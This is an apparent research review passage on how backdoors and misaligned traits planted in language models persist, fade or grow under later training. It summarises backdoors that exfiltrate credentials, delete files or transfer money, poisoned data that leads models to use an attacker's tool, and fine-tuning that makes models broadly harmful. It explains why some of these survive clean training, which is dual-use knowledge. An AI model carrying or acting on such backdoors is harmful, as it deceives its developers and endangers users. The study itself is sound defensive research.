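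They planted the switch with three data mixtures, which differed in how many planted examples a batch contained and how often such batches came. The attack success rate reached nearly 100 percent with all three. Pre-training then continued for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, with no more planted text. The success rate fell slowly, at a different pace for each mixture.

In another test, the researchers planted the same behaviour near the end of pre-training, using only five batches, and continued with clean data for the remaining thousand steps or so. The behaviour declined roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in training removed about the same number of percentage points. For example, a behaviour that had lost 20 points by step 10 would lose another 20 by step 100 and 20 more by step 1,000. This is much slower than the exponential decay that the linear theory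 predicts for opposed training.

At first, this model also tended to switch to German after strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected this quickly, while the response to the exact trigger declined slowly. The broader response therefore faded first, which does not fit well with the idea that general behaviours outlast narrow ones. One possible reason is that ordinary text is more likely to contain something resembling the trigger than the trigger itself, so clean training had more chances to correct the broader response.

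### Why crossing curves matter

Two of the three curves from the first test crossed. The backdoor from one mixture weakened faster at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer's judgement of which backdoor was more persistent would therefore have depended on when they compared the models.

This could not happen if each behaviour decayed at a single constant rate. Two behaviours that both start at 100 percent would then follow exp(−at) and exp(−bt), where t is the number of steps, and the one with the lower rate would be ahead at every step. The curves can cross if a behaviour has several parts that fade at different rates:

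share remaining = c₁ exp(−r₁t) + c₂ exp(−r₂t) + ...

Here the c's are the sizes of the parts, which add up to 1, and the r's are the rates at which they fade. Suppose half of behaviour A fades at a rate of 1/200 per step and the other half at 1/10,000, while all of behaviour B fades at 1/1,500.

| Steps of clean training | Behaviour A remaining | Behaviour B remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
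| 200 | 67% | 88% |
| 500 | 52% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 51% |
| 3,000 | 37% | 14% |

Behaviour A loses its fragile half almost at once, but the other half hardly changes, and A overtakes B after about 1,200 steps. These rates are invented, and nobody has shown that the German switch consists of parts like this. Such a mixture would also fit the logarithmic decline, because combining many widely spread rates produces a curve of roughly that shape.

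The attack success rate could also cause a crossing by itself, because it measures whether the model switches language, not how strongly it prefers to. A model that barely prefers German will start to show a lower success rate before one that prefers it overwhelmingly, even if the weaker preference is shrinking more slowly, as with starting confidence in the deliberate-forgetting experiments.

On either account, describing persistence takes at least a starting strength and a rate, or the sizes and rates of several parts. Souly and colleagues likewise remark that persistence does not seem to be one-dimensional. So no single score, for simplicity or anything else, can rank two behaviours correctly both before and after their curves cross.

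The three backdoors also had the same trigger, response and underlying model. They were equally simple by any measure based only on the behaviour, so simplicity can't explain why they declined differently. They probably did so because of how the planted examples were spread through training. There were only three mixtures, so Souly and colleagues make no claim about which kind lasts longest, and some of the difference may be chance.

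### A hundred examples of opposed training

Clean pre-training rarely trains a model to unlearn the German switch. To test training that does, Souly and colleagues paired German questions with English answers, without including the trigger. This imitates safety training, with German in place of harmful content.

They first tried this on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had taught the same switch by fine-tuning. Between 50 and 100 examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With 100 or more, its success rate fell below 30 percent, though not to zero. The researchers point out that this backdoor may have been unusually easy to weaken, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small number of weights.

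The method worked even better on Pythia, which had learned the switch in pre-training. Training on about 2,000 examples in 250 small steps reduced the success rate to almost zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction tuning on 52,000 examples.

The 1,700 steps of clean pre-training, by comparison, contained about 1.7 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, but weakened the behaviour only gradually. The behaviour and the model were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the later training. The method may explain some of the difference, since fine-tuning and pre-training use different settings and different kinds of text. But the gap is so large that the content of the examples almost certainly matters too.

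Opposed training can therefore weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger, as long as it corrects the response that the trigger produces. Questions in German prompt the model to reply in German, and the training then rewards replies in English. A developer using this method would need to know or guess what the backdoor makes the model do, but would not need to know the trigger.

The same distinction may explain Zhang and colleagues' results better than simplicity does. Harmful requests can lead a model to comply even when the trigger is absent, so training on safety data can correct that compliance. Nothing in ordinary post-training leads a model to print random characters, so it can leave a habit of printing them after a rare string unchanged.

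## Behaviours that later training does not touch

If the simplest exposure account is right, a behaviour with an unknown trigger should survive any amount of clean training, however complex the behaviour is. Experiments on software agents only partly support this. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks usually leaves a hidden behaviour unchanged, but clean supervised fine-tuning often removes most of it, even though neither kind of training includes the trigger.

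### The effect of one clean training step

The loss for a planted behaviour, L_b, is low when the model reliably gives the planted response to the trigger:

L_b = − log p(planted response | input with trigger)

A step of clean training moves the weights by −ηg_c, where η is the step size and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. With g_b as the gradient of L_b, the approximation for old and new tasks becomes

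change in L_b ≈ g_b · (−ηg_c) = −η (g_b · g_c)

The behaviour's complexity does not appear in this formula, so it can matter only through its effect on the gradients. If the two gradients are unrelated, the step leaves a complex behaviour as intact as a simple one. In a model with 7 billion weights, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√(7 billion), or 0.00001, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means identical directions.

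Suppose a network recognises a trigger with a single ReLU unit, which adds up the evidence for the trigger and outputs zero unless the total passes a threshold. On clean inputs the total stays well below the threshold, so slightly changing the unit's incoming weights leaves its output at zero. Changing its outgoing weights also has no effect, because they multiply that zero. All the unit's gradients are therefore exactly zero, and training on clean inputs cannot alter it. Many language models use smoother units whose output is small but not quite zero when they are off, so they are less fully protected from this training.

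The formula also has a blind spot. Once a model has learned a behaviour thoroughly, L_b is near its minimum and g_b is itself close to zero, whatever the clean data contain. The next term of the approximation then matters more:

½ η² (g_c · H_b g_c)

H_b is the Hessian of L_b, the table of curvatures from Ung and colleagues' account of forgetting. At a minimum of L_b, the H_b term is never negative, so clean training can weaken the behaviour by moving the weights in a curved direction but cannot strengthen it.

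### Weight decay

Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that receives no gradient then follows

weight after t steps = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting weight ≈ exp(−ηλt) × starting weight

where λ sets the strength of the decay. Machinery that the training data use gets a gradient that can restore it. Unused machinery gets none, so it fades.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a computation. The paper argues that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces the right answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights with each added example, while the general rule needs the same weights for any number. When the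 researchers trained a network that had learned the rule on a much smaller set of examples, it could fall back to memorising. A circuit that no example uses is an extreme case, because weight decay shrinks its weights and training on the examples does nothing to counteract that.

However, weight decay is slow at typical fine-tuning settings. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, an unused weight shrinks by 0.3 percent in 3,000 steps and takes almost 700,000 steps to halve. With a pre-training step size of 0.0003, it would halve in about 23,000 steps. Weight decay could therefore erase an unused behaviour over a long pre-training run, but could hardly do so during fine-tuning.

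It might also act faster on complex behaviours. If a behaviour depends on four layers in sequence, and each passes on a signal in proportion to its weights, shrinking each layer's weights by 10 percent cuts the final signal by 34 percent. Real networks rescale signals between layers, which would reduce this effect.

Other routine measures can have side effects on planted behaviours. *Angel or Demon* (2026) examines techniques that preserve reinforcement-learning agents' ability to learn. Across 14,664 combinations of technique and attack scenario, all but one of the techniques weakened backdoors.

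### Clean training of software agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models and tracked it through the training a developer might give them. The backdoor made an agent try to send a file of passwords and access keys to an outside server when it read code containing a particular comment.

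Clean training began with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on records of solved programming problems, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning gave full reward for a working fix and partial reward for one that resembled the reference solution. The table shows how many of 100 test situations containing the trigger set off the planted command.

| | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 30 billion weights |
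|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at a random point, after planting | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8 | 20 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| Trigger at the earliest possible point, after supervised fine-tuning | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, though the decline was uneven and the success rate sometimes recovered temporarily. Reinforcement learning then changed very little. Even the rise from 6 to 12 was only six test cases, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again. Further clean fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model reduced the behaviour again but did not eliminate it.

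These agents were not very capable. Planting the backdoor had cut the largest model's success rate on 300 real software problems from 33.7 to 6.7 percent. A backdoor might fade differently in a model that kept more of its ability.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the reasoning behind the first-order formula. They compared versions of a model that differed either in how strongly the trigger produced the planted response or in how compatible the planted and clean gradients were, with the other property kept roughly constant. The planted response survived supervised fine-tuning better when the trigger produced it more strongly or when the gradients were more compatible. The trigger and response were the same throughout, so differences in simplicity could not have caused these results.

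Reinforcement learning also left a backdoor in place when no clean supervised stage came before it. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a coding agent with 4 billion weights showed its planted behaviour in 94.8 percent of triggered cases before reinforcement learning and 96.2 percent after 12 steps. A second agent showed it in 82.2 percent of cases after 12 steps and 83.8 percent after 22. The agents also regained most or all of the ordinary skill they had lost when the backdoor was planted. These runs were very short, but Hu and colleagues report a similar result for an agent backdoor planted during pre-training. Preference training left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes weakened it slightly.

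### Why reinforcement learning often leaves a hidden behaviour alone

Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's answers more probable and others less so. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work out what this does to a trait, by which they mean any property of the answers that can be scored. Let s be an answer's score, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. For a fixed set of prompts,

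change in average trait = average of (ω × s) − average of s = Cov(ω, s)

The last step holds because ω averages 1. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait gain probability and negative when they lose it. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a population.

If none of the answers shows the trait, s is zero for all of them, and the trait can neither grow nor shrink on those prompts. This is the case for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training tasks. Training could still change the response to triggered prompts through the shared weights, but the reward does not directly affect that response.

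The same method can be very effective against a fault that does appear during the training tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics solutions, some or all of which contained faulty reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning with ordinary problems. Accuracy returned almost to the level of models that had learned from correct solutions, even when every fine-tuning solution was faulty. Faulty reasoning could appear on any problem, and it lost reward whenever it led to a wrong answer.

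A behaviour that never appears in training can still become less likely if it competes with one that does. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model chooses between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is occasionally the better choice after the key has failed. Where such a switch was rare, reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key and the probabilities have to add up to 1. A backdoor's planted response competes with the normal one mainly on triggered inputs, so it avoids this competition as long as the trigger is absent.

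### When the hidden behaviour earns reward

Reinforcement learning can also revive a behaviour that has almost disappeared. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled. After supervised fine-tuning, they did so in at most 0.2 percent of cases. After reinforcement learning, they did so in 40 to 98 percent of cases on inputs like those used in training, and 13 to 30 percent on other test inputs. The tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts. The attacker had not altered the tasks, the reward or the training procedure.

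A developer who tested the model before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no sign of the behaviour. Even a measured rate of zero does not rule it out, because that means only that the behaviour did not appear in the test runs.

The growth of a rare behaviour depends on both how often it appears and how much reward it earns. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains this for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If a behaviour appears in about two of every thousand answers, and those two score better than the rest, the next thousand will probably contain slightly more. Growth then speeds up until few alternatives remain.

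The Beam researchers fitted a single constant on one training run. They used it, along with measurements from before training, to predict whether various misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related equation for the reward predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. These predictions require a behaviour's frequency and payoff, but not an estimate of its complexity.

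Training can strengthen a behaviour that nobody meant to reward. Soubki and colleagues gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following hints had often earned reward, so training strengthened a general habit of deference. The covariance formula accounted closely for the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

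Exposure is therefore a poor guide if it means only whether a behaviour appears in later training. Training can act on a behaviour that appears, but the reward determines whether the behaviour is strengthened or weakened. If a bad habit is rewarded, the more often it appears, the less likely training is to correct it.

### Training in a second backdoor

A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor could plant a second one with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 runs with a tool-using agent built on Qwen3-8B. The four types of trigger were a location in the model's instructions, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style of writing. The triggered actions included deleting files, changing a password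 and transferring money.

The researchers sorted the runs by what happened to the original backdoor after they trained in the second one. They applied the rules below in order.

| Outcome | Rule | Number or share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Persisted | The original trigger still sets off its own response in more than 15% of cases | 15 runs |
| Rerouted | The original trigger now sets off the second backdoor's response in more than 15% of cases | 19 runs |
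| Erased | The original response appears in at most 5% of cases, with no rerouting | About 56% |
| Partly survived | Anything else | 10 runs |

The paper reports that about 44 percent of backdoors were not erased, but 15, 19 and 10 add up to 44 runs, which is only 38 percent of 115. The appendix also has a category for runs in which the second backdoor failed to install. If there were 15 of these and the percentages refer to the other 100 runs, then 56 erased and 44 surviving backdoors would match every figure, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. Erasure was the most common outcome under any reading.

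"Persisted" is also a generous label, because it covers a backdoor that has fallen from nearly 100 percent to 16.

No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type. Training in the second backdoor either erased the first or redirected it. For example, the original city might now set off the response planted for the second city. The likely reason is that the training data taught the agent to announce a trigger before acting on it, with the same phrase for every trigger of a type. Training on the second city could then attach a new action to that shared phrase, even though the original city never appeared in the later training.

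This is a form of partial exposure, so a backdoor may not survive later training even if its trigger never came up. Backdoors with different types of trigger had less in common and sometimes persisted.

Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. The original backdoor ended up below 5 percent in 21 of 22 runs when they taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action. Adding the second backdoor had probably already erased many of the originals, so the later training may account for only part of the result. They also made all the backdoors in much the same way. A backdoor made by someone else might share fewer steps with the developer's own and be harder to remove with this method.

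### Behaviours edited directly into the weights

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training examples, by activation steering. They record the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and average it over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that activity associated with a behaviour such as refusing. Researchers can then edit the weights to weaken or strengthen the model's activity along that direction.

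*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* reports such edits in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit suppressed refusals, and another made answers shorter. The researchers then gave each model either 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human preferences, and calculated how much of the edit's effect remained:

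preservation = (original level − level after training) / (original level − level after the edit)

A value of 1 means that the effect survived in full, and 0 means that the model went back to its original behaviour.

| Average of five models | Refusals of harmful requests | Length of answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 68.6 |
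| Preservation | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 |
| Preservation | 0.98 | 1.03 |

About one in a thousand supervised examples contained a refusal, and these were apparently enough to undo 69 percent of the edit that suppressed refusals. The edit had not removed the models' ability to refuse, which probably made the behaviour easy to bring back. Few examples directly opposed the edit that shortened answers, and it lasted better on average.

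The reinforcement-learning data contained a similar share of harmful prompts, and complying with them earned low reward, but refusals hardly returned. The covariance formula suggests that training had too few refusals to strengthen. If one prompt in a thousand calls for a refusal, and the edited model refuses 6 percent of those prompts, then only about six answers in 100,000 are such refusals. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the researchers do not compare them formally.

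Exposure doesn't explain all the results. The three Llama models kept the full reduction in answer length after supervised fine-tuning, but two other models lost most or all of it after training on the same data. Qwen3-14B gave short answers to begin with, so a change of about ten tokens was enough to lower its score sharply. SOLAR-10.7B's answers returned to their original length.

Even where fine-tuning brought refusals back, it left the edit to the weights almost entirely in place, reversing at most 0.79 percent of it. The models seem to have recovered the behaviour through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

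### Why clean data erodes behaviours it never evokes

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour fell from 100 percent to 20 percent or less, even though the clean examples contained neither the trigger nor the planted command. Simpler models show a similar loss. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that representative backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. One ordinary backdoor, in a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, fell from 100 to 70 percent after training on clean reviews.

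For that backdoor, the cosine between the planted and clean gradients was 0.20, which Cui and colleagues describe as a misalignment that suppressed the backdoor. But under the first-order formula, a positive cosine means clean training should have strengthened the behaviour slightly, so this single similarity score did not correctly predict the direction of change. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients with respect to the activity in the model's final layer, and the sign might be different for the weights as a whole. It might also have changed during training.

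A better explanation may be that the planted response competes with the normal one. Let the trigger add a certain amount to the score of the planted response, and let the surrounding text favour the normal response by some other amount. With two possible responses,

probability of planted response = 1 / (1 + exp(preference for normal response − push from trigger))

Suppose the trigger's push toward the planted response is 8 and the model's preference for its normal response is 5. The planted response then appears 95 percent of the time. Clean training on similar tasks raises that preference to 10 but leaves the trigger's push at 8, so the planted response now appears 12 percent of the time.

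These numbers are invented, but the explanation fits several findings. It would account for how a behaviour can disappear while the mechanism behind it remains, as with the steering edits, and why stronger backdoors are more likely to survive, as Zhan and colleagues found. The gradients in the first-order formula are related after all, because a triggered input is mostly ordinary text. The clean and planted tasks therefore share the weights that handle that text and push them in opposite directions.

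On this view, clean data should weaken a backdoor more when it resembles the setting in which the trigger would appear. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in programming tasks and then trained on more programming tasks, which is close to the best case for removing it. Fine-tuning on poetry might have left more of the backdoor in place.

Drift in the model's internal features may also stop a trigger from working. A trigger detector in a late layer depends on the output of earlier layers. If clean training changes how those layers represent code comments, the detector may stop recognising the trigger even though its own weights haven't changed. Cui and colleagues mention this risk for training on new kinds of text.

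Adam and its variants, which most developers use instead of plain gradient descent, can add to the drift because they divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight with tiny but consistent gradients can then move about as far as one with large gradients. As a result, units that are nearly off may lose their protection, though units that are completely off keep it.

How far the weights moved could also help explain why supervised fine-tuning did so much more damage than reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues trained their models for 3,000 steps with supervised fine-tuning but only 150 with reinforcement learning. Larger updates from supervised fine-tuning would also fit Morris and colleagues' experiment with 13 trainable parameters. It would be fairer to compare the two methods after each had moved the weights equally far.

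A trigger's simplicity could still affect how long it lasts. If clean training works mainly by strengthening the normal response, a complex trigger should last as long as a simple one of equal strength. If triggers fail mainly because of drift, one that depends on many features should fail sooner, because a change in any of them could break it. Researchers could test this by planting simple and complex triggers of equal strength, then measuring each trigger's strength and the preference for the normal response separately during clean training.

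## Broad traits compared with narrow ones

A language model trained to give bad answers on one subject often starts to misbehave on many others. A narrow habit would have fitted the training data just as well, so this is good evidence that a general disposition can be easier to learn than a conditional behaviour. But the broad trait does not seem to be harder to train away. About a hundred good examples can undo most of it, and what remains tends to appear in contexts that resemble the original training.

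### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The new training data contained only code, but the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). A "misaligned" model is, roughly, one that acts against human interests. Using the same method, He and colleagues made their broadly harmful model.

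*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts misbehaviour as broad only if it occurs outside the subject the model was fine-tuned on. It excludes answers that are bad only because fine-tuning has damaged the model's abilities.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

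A broad trait can still be stronger on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so the relationship is probably looser for single prompts. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

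Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or sports summaries, and tested them on all 12. Misbehaviour spread more strongly to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. A model that learned to give bad medical advice would thus be more likely to give bad financial advice than bad medical summaries. The trait these models learn is somewhere between a pure disposition and a conditional behaviour.

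### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Soligo and colleagues showed that general misalignment is much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). To compare the two, Soligo's team first had to make a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, which was difficult.

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40 percent of general ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when good advice on other subjects made up five-sixths of the data. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the general misbehaviour disappeared, but so did most of the bad medical advice, which the model then gave less than 5 percent of the time.

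What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

total loss = error on the bad medical answers + β × divergence from the original model on other subjects

The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. β sets the weight given to this divergence. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no harmful answers to the general test questions. With a smaller β, some models looked narrow at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made, which means the broad trait was already present but too weak to show.

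The researchers made broad and narrow versions in three ways, all acting on one middle layer of a 48-layer model. Two used LoRA adapters, which are small add-on tables of weights. The third added a fixed list of numbers to the layer's activity. Since that list is the same for every input, it can't contain a test for medical questions. Later layers must already have treated medical and other questions differently, so limiting the behaviour to medical questions probably required little change to this model.

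### Efficiency and stability

Soligo's team call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. They multiplied each learned change by a range of factors, altering its size (norm) but not its direction, and measured the loss on the bad medical answers each time. The general solution's lowest loss was below the narrow one's, and it usually reached that loss at a smaller norm.

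Stability is how well a solution withstands disturbance. The researchers replaced each learned change x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, then x′ is too, so the noise turns the change without lengthening it. With ε at 0.6, for example, x′ contains 80 percent of the original change and 60 percent of the noise. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three set-ups.

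In the last test, the researchers removed the penalty and kept training models that had learned the narrow solution on the same bad medical advice. The models became broadly misaligned.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
| Harmful answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Lowest loss on the bad medical answers | Lower | Higher |
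| Size of change at which the loss is lowest | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss under noise | Slower | Faster |
| Effect of changing the penalty and training on | Becomes narrow, eventually, when the penalty is added | Becomes general when the penalty is lifted |

This is the most direct evidence that training favours a general trait over a conditional one with the same content. The conditional trait also seems hard to reach by accident. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several step-size schedules, and found no run that fitted the data equally well and stayed clearly better behaved on other subjects.

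However, the drift from narrow to general is weak evidence about persistence. It happened while the model was still training on harmful answers, which reinforce the general trait as much as the narrow one. To test removal, both models would have to be trained on good answers, or on something unrelated, and then compared for how much misbehaviour remained. The last row of the table also shows that the models moved in whichever direction lowered the current loss, and that the general solution was no more permanent than the narrow one once it was penalised.

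The noise test comes closer to measuring persistence, and its result agrees with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that noise destroys fast waves before slow ones. It shows that bad medical advice withstands noise better when it is part of a broad trait. But because the test tracked only the loss on medical answers, it doesn't show how long the harmful answers to general questions would have lasted.

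Part of the difference in loss may come from the method. The narrow solution was trained to fit the medical data while keeping the model's behaviour fixed elsewhere. The general solution did not have this second constraint, which usually makes a model fit the data less well.

The general solution also made the model's output diverge from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution did, on both medical and general questions, even though the underlying change to the model was usually smaller. If the linear theory applies here, a change with such a strong effect on the output is quick to learn and to reverse, so opposed training should remove the general solution easily.

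### Why a broad rule fits narrow data

It seems odd that a model would predict bad medical advice better if it is also harmful on every other subject. One of the researchers proposed that this happens because the "gate", the part of a narrow model that identifies medical questions, makes mistakes. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, even if such mistakes are rare.

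Suppose a general model gives each bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9, while a narrow model has a gate that detects 98 percent of the medical questions. The narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 when the gate detects the question as medical and 0.001 when it doesn't.

| | General model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the bad answer | 0.90 | 0.93 |
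| Average loss | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With these invented figures, the narrow model is better on average but still has the higher loss, because almost three quarters of its loss comes from the 2 percent of questions that its gate missed. Language models are very good at recognising medical questions, but a gate can add to the loss without failing outright. If a model is only 95 percent sure that a question about jaw pain is medical rather than dental, it has to hedge, while a model that is always harmful does not. The data also doesn't reward having a gate, since every training question is medical.

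If gate errors are the reason, an easier condition should make the model narrower. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports a test in which every training example began with an odd system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), such as "[FLAMINGO BURRITO]". The resulting model behaved almost normally on general questions under its usual system prompt, but with the odd prompt it was as misaligned as a model fine-tuned without one. This fits the gate explanation and Lovering and colleagues' work on extractability, because a fixed string is an easy feature to pick up. The results on medical questions fit less well. The model gave bad medical advice with or without the odd prompt, so it had learned to respond to either the prompt or the medical topic. There was only one training run for each prompt.

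A participant in an online discussion of the narrow and general solutions made a more general argument. Changing a model's personality only requires shifting its average output, and every training example pushes that average in the same direction. To teach an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when given a password, training has to make the output depend on the input. The personality change is zeroth-order and the conditional one is first-order, much as "always act" has degree 0 and the simplest condition on a bit has degree 1. The participant added that the distinction is not sharp, since some personalities are themselves conditional. For example, a model with the character of someone gaming a test might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones.

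According to the same comment, another language model had written the bad advice after being given a short instruction to be subtly harmful. A model trained on that advice may need to learn little more than the instruction. Bad advice written by people is probably less uniform, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on the most down-voted answers from a chemistry forum.

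All these arguments are about which behaviour a model learns, not how long that behaviour lasts, so they support only the first premise of the simplicity argument.

### Shared prompt text as a hidden trigger

The Piggyback Hypothesis (2026) offers a rival account, in which a trait spreads from one subject to another through tokens that nearly all prompts share. Conversations with a chatbot usually contain the same markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and often the same default system prompt. Training on bad medical advice could lead the model to associate harmful behaviour with this shared text, and so to behave harmfully in conversations about other subjects. On this account, the apparent disposition is a conditional behaviour whose trigger is almost always present.

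Some results suggest this. In tests of emergent misalignment, models misbehaved much more when the prompt format labelled them as the assistant than as "User_2". Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, warn that a fixed, arbitrary prompt used throughout training can stop a trait from appearing without that prompt. The flamingo experiment is an example, but the gate explanation predicts the same result, because the odd prompt is also an easy condition to learn. The "User_2" result is equally ambiguous, since a model that has learned to play a harmful assistant may not apply that role to a second user.

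A strict version of the account, in which the trait depends on the exact tokens, looks doubtful. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* describes a model trained with the irrelevant sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." That sentence came to trigger misalignment, but four sentences that were not in the model's training triggered it just as strongly. The model may have learned to respond to any irrelevant sentence in that position.

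Wang and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character that the model learned to imitate in pre-training. Li and colleagues dispute this because prompting a model to play an evil character does not produce the decline with distance that they found after fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation is based on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

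If a trait is tied to text that most prompts share, almost any later training conversation could correct it, whatever the subject. Later training would be much less likely to reach a trait tied to an unusual system prompt.

### How many examples reverse it

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on good data after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 examples of secure code, 2 percent of the number of insecure ones, reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

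Of the two repaired models, the one trained on good health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Training on a subject other than code had mostly removed the broad trait but left more of the narrow habit, which is the opposite of what the simplicity argument predicts.

Askin and colleagues found similar results with many more pairings. They trained misaligned models on good answers from each of their 12 combinations of subject and task, and most of these brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The choice of task therefore mattered much less for removing misalignment than for causing it. When one model learned from another, a well-behaved teacher also restored good behaviour almost completely, while a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misbehaviour. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already received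 extensive safety training. Reversal may be quick partly because it returns a model to behaviour that earlier training had reinforced much more.

The figure of a hundred or so examples for repairing a model applies to particular datasets, and differences in style may account for part of it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed of the repair disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again.

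There is no sign that the broad trait is unusually hard to train away. Training on a small amount of health advice reversed most of the damage done by 6,000 examples of insecure code, which we would not expect if broad traits resisted training.

### What survives in particular contexts

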